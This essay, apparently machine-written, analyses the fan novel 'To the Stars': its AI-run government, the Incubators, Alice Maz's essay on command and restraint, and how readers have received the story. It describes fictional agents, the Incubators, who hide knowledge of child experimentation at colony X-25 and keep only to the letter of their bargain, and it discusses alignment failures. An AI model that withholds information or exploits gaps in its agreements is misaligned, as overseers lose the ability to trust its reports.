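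Yuma's advisory AI is called MG, also the military's abbreviation for a magical girl. She appears as a hologram and knows Yuma well. According to TV Tropes, MG explains that Yuma finds the idea of romance disgusting after Yuma playfully avoids admitting it. An AI that shares so much of a politician's life would be very useful to anyone who wanted to check up on her.

### Bargaining with the Incubators

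Nobody expects Kyubey to care about people the way Clarisse seems to. In the first chapter of *To the Stars*, he tells Mami that he has found a girl with potential at Ryouko's school, and that another Incubator can recruit her. Mami is relieved and a little ashamed of it. Kyubey can't understand the feeling, but he tries to reason with her. He points out that others are doing the work and that Mami will be blameless, because the girl will contract happily without her, but this doesn't make Mami feel any better.

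Kyubey considers only whether Mami's actions change the outcome. If the girl would contract anyway, he reasons, Mami has nothing to regret. His argument is logical, but it doesn't address what bothers Mami, which is that she belongs to an organisation that sends children to war, whoever persuades them.

But he isn't hostile, and he admits his mistakes. He objects when Mami breaks the regulations by going to fight the demons alone, then apologises because Ryouko would have died if Mami had listened, which would also have lost him a contract.

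The Incubators keep their side of the bargain, and TV Tropes notes that they are not allowed to lie to a girl they hope to recruit, a rule that doesn't apply to the government's propaganda. But they can leave things out, and according to Hieronym's summary, they promised humanity the stars without mentioning the aliens. One reader in the Sufficient Velocity thread suspected that the Incubators are so well known for honesty that nobody would notice an occasional lie. Another suggested that Kyubey could truthfully deny reading Ryouko's mind because he had been writing to it.

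The most disturbing example is the colony X-25, which readers describe on TV Tropes. A cult made up mostly of grieving relatives of dead magical girls set out to found a colony and disappeared. Everyone assumed the aliens had killed them, but they had reached a planet, where their leader, Grigori DeWitt, tried to mass-produce magical girls by cloning. One of the clones, Sacnite, was four years old. She had brain implants that could kill her if she disobeyed, and another girl's childhood memories.

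Kyubey later reveals that the Incubators had known about the colony all along. According to TV Tropes, they didn't warn Governance because they wanted to see the results, and they gave up only when the project was clearly leading nowhere. The other TV Tropes page describes how it ended. Kyubey passed over the colony's other potential magical girls until he found one who would make the right wish. Sacnite wished for someone to stop the project and rescue them, and a distress signal brought Governance to the planet. (It then told the public most of the truth, since a cover-up would have been almost impossible and the cult made Governance look good.)

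Kyubey's choice saved the surviving children, but an Incubator acting out of mercy would have saved them much earlier. As long as the cloning might produce more magical girls, the Incubators had a reason to let it continue. Once it had failed, they could end it and gain a contract at the same time. Sacnite got what she sincerely wanted, and the Incubators broke no promises.

The weakness of managing a powerful agent by bargaining is that a bargain covers only what people thought to put in it. Apparently nobody had asked the Incubators to report colonies that experimented on children. To get such a promise, the MSY would have had to foresee something like X-25 and offer the Incubators a good enough reason to agree. Bargaining also depends on having something the other side wants. The Incubators need the energy human emotions create, and if they found a better source, they would have no obvious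 reason to keep dealing with humanity.

An AI with human morals should have reported X-25 without anyone asking. The great advantage of the Trusted Computing Framework is that morals also apply to situations nobody foresaw. But people who trust an AI's morals have less reason to watch what it does. Hardly anyone was looking for a flaw in the Framework, whereas the older magical girls have distrusted the Incubators for centuries and know roughly what they want.

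Ryouko's way of dealing with Clarisse, her TacComp, is somewhere in between. She relies on Clarisse's good intentions but also questions it, complains when it holds something back and asks why it has hesitated. This works as long as Clarisse answers honestly, and Ryouko still depends on the Framework for that.

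## What the author and readers have said about this society

Hieronym has written two summaries of *To the Stars*, and only the one on AO3 mentions AI. It describes a government, half of it AI, that wants to remake Earth according to its own "vision of utopia", and says that much remains secret. The FanFiction.net summary is about Kyubey's promise of the stars.

The vision is the government's, and Hieronym neither endorses nor rejects it. The shadows are also a little less sinister than they sound. One of the secrets comes into the open when the aliens arrive. That secret must be the existence of the magical girls, which the MSY had kept hidden, not the government.

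Hieronym's chapter notes can be more light-hearted. TV Tropes reproduces one from chapter 38, in which Hieronym looks for a good quotation, resolves not to use *Sid Meier's Alpha Centauri* this time, searches forever and finds one, only to realise that it is in the game. *Alpha Centauri* is a strategy game from 1999 in which factions with rival ideologies settle a distant planet. Its technologies and buildings come with quotations, some from real philosophers and others from the game's own characters, much like Hieronym's epigraphs. The game therefore probably influenced how Hieronym presents this world. It is weaker evidence of where Governance came from, because a writer can borrow a game's quotations without its politics. (Hieronym also blamed two of the *Civilization* games for the late arrival of chapter 21.)

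In 2015, a Reddit reader quoted on Fanlore wrote that the story was meant to be soft science fiction and "went harder than the author intended". The reader gave no source, but if so, Governance may have developed as Hieronym wrote instead of starting as a thesis about AI. Hieronym also answers questions about the setting on Tumblr, although the TV Tropes editors remark that most of the questions are nonsensical.

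### Alice Maz on command and restraint

Alice Maz treats Governance as a serious contribution to political philosophy. Her essay probably dates from late 2023 or early 2024, because she had been using ChatGPT over the previous year and had more recently begun to show it screenshots, which OpenAI first allowed in autumn 2023.

Maz argues that a capable autocrat can act quickly, but nothing prevents abuses once he or his successor goes bad. A republic has restraints, but obstruction and influence-peddling can paralyse it until people start to want a dictator. In her reading, Governance takes as much of the autocrat's power of command as it dares. Merging is crucial because Representatives who share one mind can trade their constituents' interests against each other without deadlock. Governance then gives up much of the speed it gains for things it values more, such as meetings that people can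 follow. She compares this to programmers using some of a faster computer's extra power to make their work more pleasant.

She thinks the American government has lost this balance. Passing twelve spending bills a year became too hard, so Congress bundles them into one bill that has to pass, and members attach provisions that would fail on their own. Presidents who can't get laws through Congress rule by executive order, repeatedly imposing and lifting rules. The government ends up less restrained than it would be if Congress worked normally. Adding courts and elections to Governance could cause the same problem, since officials who can't act openly may find a worse way to act.

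Maz's most useful idea is the distinction between the Core Rights and Governance ideology. She regards the rights as moral principles that people have to take on faith, and the ideology as rules that the government keeps because they are useful. She complains that people often present a merely useful rule as sacred to make it seem more morally important than it is, and she doesn't consider even voting sacred.

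The distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because a useful rule can leave a right with little content. The right to leave is a Core Right, while the restrictions on space travel are only ideology, and Governance intends to be the only government anywhere. Someone on Earth who wants to leave Governance has nowhere to go and probably can't afford to travel into space.

Maz admits that the question of who enforces limits on a ruler has always bothered her. A ruler can ignore limits that nobody can enforce, and anyone who can enforce them is the real ruler. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, defined the sovereign as whoever can declare a state of exception. By that test, the super-Representative of Emergency Mode Level Two would be sovereign, since it can invoke Level Three and suspend the Core Rights.

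She dislikes Schmitt and replies that rulers never really act alone. A judge can sentence a man to death but can't shoot him in the street, because other people know the proper procedure and would punish the judge. Even a coup succeeds only if enough officials go along with it. The common people of ancient Rome won concessions from their rulers five times by walking out. Belief in natural law used to restrain rulers too, but she thinks it worked only while nobody could imagine questioning it.

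She thinks better rules aren't enough, because rules never cover every case. She contrasts the judges of the early Franks, who carried the law in their heads, with an ideal bureaucracy whose clerks decide nothing. Real systems need some of both, so somebody's judgement always matters. She also believes that every privileged class eventually finds a way to pass on its privileges, however well people design the system. She proposes cultivating civic virtue, so that rulers and ministers care about the outcome for its own sake. She calls herself a Confucian and quotes the ancient philosopher Xunzi, who wrote that "there are no rules creating order of themselves".

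Maz hopes Governance will inspire real inventions, as the novel *Snow Crash* did. Yet she is sceptical of AGI (AI with general abilities like a human's) and dismissive of the alignment problem (how to make AIs reliably pursue the goals people intend). She expects "much better tools for human hands" instead of independent minds.

Much of her argument works without aligned AIs, since any state can distinguish rights from useful rules and can suffer from too much obstruction. Her reply to Schmitt is harder to apply to Governance, because it relies on many people who decide separately and fear what the others will do. The AIs in Governance share one framework, so whoever compromised it could corrupt nearly all of them at once, and at Level Two no separate Representative would be left to refuse an order.

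Her appeal to virtue depends even more on the story's solution, because the AI Representatives get their virtue from the Trusted Computing Framework. Without it, someone would have to make them virtuous by other means, which is itself the alignment problem.

Maz could answer that she wants humans in charge, with AIs as extensions of their minds. She uses ChatGPT this way, and its false answers don't trouble her because she asks it for facts only when she can judge or easily check the answer. This is sensible for someone studying a maths textbook. But a human Representative who attends several accelerated meetings at once, while an advisory AI does some of the thinking, couldn't check the AI's work in the same way. So the government Maz admires needs a solution to alignment, even though her general political theory doesn't.

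One reader commented that the essay made AI-mediated politics feel "real and yes alluring". Another couldn't find out what *To the Stars* was. The essay describes Governance's constitution but never mentions the magical girls, so anyone who first encounters Governance there doesn't learn about their conscription.

### Utopia or dystopia

TV Tropes editors disagree about what to call the society that recruits the magical girls. One compares it to "a bizarrely happy Starship Troopers", a reference to Robert Heinlein's novel about a militarised Earth fighting alien bugs. Another argues that Earth would have been a genuine utopia if the aliens hadn't invaded.

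The case for calling this society a dystopia starts with surveillance. One editor finds it less sinister than in most such stories but calls the "Orwellian undertones" unavoidable. People who want a very private conversation go to the catacombs of Paris, one of the few places on Earth safe from electronic monitoring. Control also extends to people's bodies. Everyone carries nanomachines that prevent disease and ageing but also freeze the muscles of anyone who tries to use violence against another person. This is apparently part of how Governance keeps the United Front's promise to end violence.

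The propaganda is gentler. People call their own period "The Future", and an editor suspects that Governance encourages this, which makes Ryouko's grandfather's complaint at breakfast more pointed. The entry for "Gilded Cage" describes an Earth where people are safe and get everything they need for free, but hardly anyone can afford to leave. Other entries criticise the recruitment of children and the law against discouraging them from joining.

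An editor defends the surveillance as impartial, saying that it lets the government know what everybody needs, doesn't intrude on private affairs without good reason, and makes corruption almost impossible to conceal. The last claim is hard to accept, because the same page describes a conspiracy that Governance and the MSY failed to notice for decades. The surveillance seems to work much better on ordinary citizens than on powerful people with something to hide.

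Other editors point to the war. One writes that humanity might well have fallen without the newly contracted girls who went straight to the front, and adds that some people in the government want to stop using children this way. This is a strong argument for conscription if only magical girls could stop the Cephalopods. Another editor notes that very few people seem to object to the thirty years of service. This is a weaker argument for conscription, because teachers have to keep quiet and parents are not allowed to discourage their daughters.

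The war also can't excuse what Governance did before it. The misleading documentary about Lei Fang dates from when Governance wanted a fleet, most likely to control the colonies. TV Tropes reports that Governance conquered a few small private colonies over their questionable practices. Some of the larger colonies may have been unwilling to merge completely with Earth, but the alien invasion postponed that dispute.

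Defenders have better evidence in the limits on Governance's power. It guarantees everyone on Earth a comfortable income, but the colonies have kept capitalist economies and some poverty with them. Some people have also lived outside its rules. Geneticists who thought the restrictions on altering the body were too strict founded a colony of floating cities and gradually gave its population attachments for wings and tails. Around the third generation, some colonists wanted to go further, and the dispute became a civil war that few survived. The disaster makes the restrictions look wise, but it isn't evidence that they would be wise outside the story, because Hieronym chose the outcome.

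### Readers on the AIs

Much of the praise for the story concerns the setting as a whole. In *Space Meguca Is About A Meguca In The Space*, a TV Tropes review from August 2014, communistbeans called the work that went into the government, economy and culture "mind-boggling". In an Anime News Network passage published on 7 July 2021 and reprinted by Fanlore, Morrissy described a "post-capitalist" world where magical girls are openly allied with the military. Morrissy called the story a "full-fledged saga" with a far more elaborate setting than the anime's, and used it to argue that Urobuchi wasn't the only person who could tell good stories in this universe. Neither the review nor the reprinted passage mentions AI.

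Fans also have a subreddit, a Discord channel and the thread on Sufficient Velocity, where debates about Clarisse and the Incubators mainly concern how the story's world works.

Rationalists have discussed the story little, considering its influence on Yudkowsky. His own invented world, dath ilan, has received more attention. In *review planecrash*, a LessWrong reviewer discusses the worldview behind dath ilan, "an alternative quasi-utopian Earth". A LessWrong list of eleven utopian or nearly utopian works includes dath ilan but not *To the Stars*.

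In *Utopia links*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky shares readers' suggestions for fictional utopias, and he doesn't mention Hieronym's story either. The story's length may be one reason. Karnofsky includes the epilogue of *Worth the Candle*, a serial of 254 chapters, but says he hasn't read it because it is so long. He also suggests watching programmes with little violence or material scarcity, such as *The Great British Baking Show*, and a novel about an interstellar war would fit poorly with these.

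*Three Fables of Magical Girls and Longtermism* connects the anime with AI only as a joke, casting the Incubators as reckless developers. Kyubey can't stop a wish once a girl has made it, so he has to hope she wants something compatible with his goals. Hieronym's Kyubey is more careful, as his choice of Sacnite at X-25 shows.

A commenter under the post says that a magical girl's wish solved alignment in *To the Stars* "or, perhaps, made [it] possible at all". The commenter quotes Volokhov's account of the Pretoria machine, which understood that people would disapprove of what it had done but never understood why. Volokhov therefore needed more than an AI that could predict people's moral judgements. According to the commenter, his solution was something like a chain of AIs designing other AIs, within a framework that provably corrects errors, until the result stops changing. That alone wouldn't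 make the result good, because the chain could settle on bad morals as firmly as on good ones. The proof would also have to show that the final design had the morals people wanted.

If the wish only gave Volokhov the idea, somebody else might have had it later without magic. If the wish changed the world so that such a method could exist, nobody without an Incubator could repeat his success. The footnote to his interview gives only the timing, which fits either explanation. Vyslante, a reviewer quoted on Fanlore, noticed a similar difficulty in 2016, writing that it was hard to judge how realistic the story's science was because literal magic could justify every gap in the explanation.
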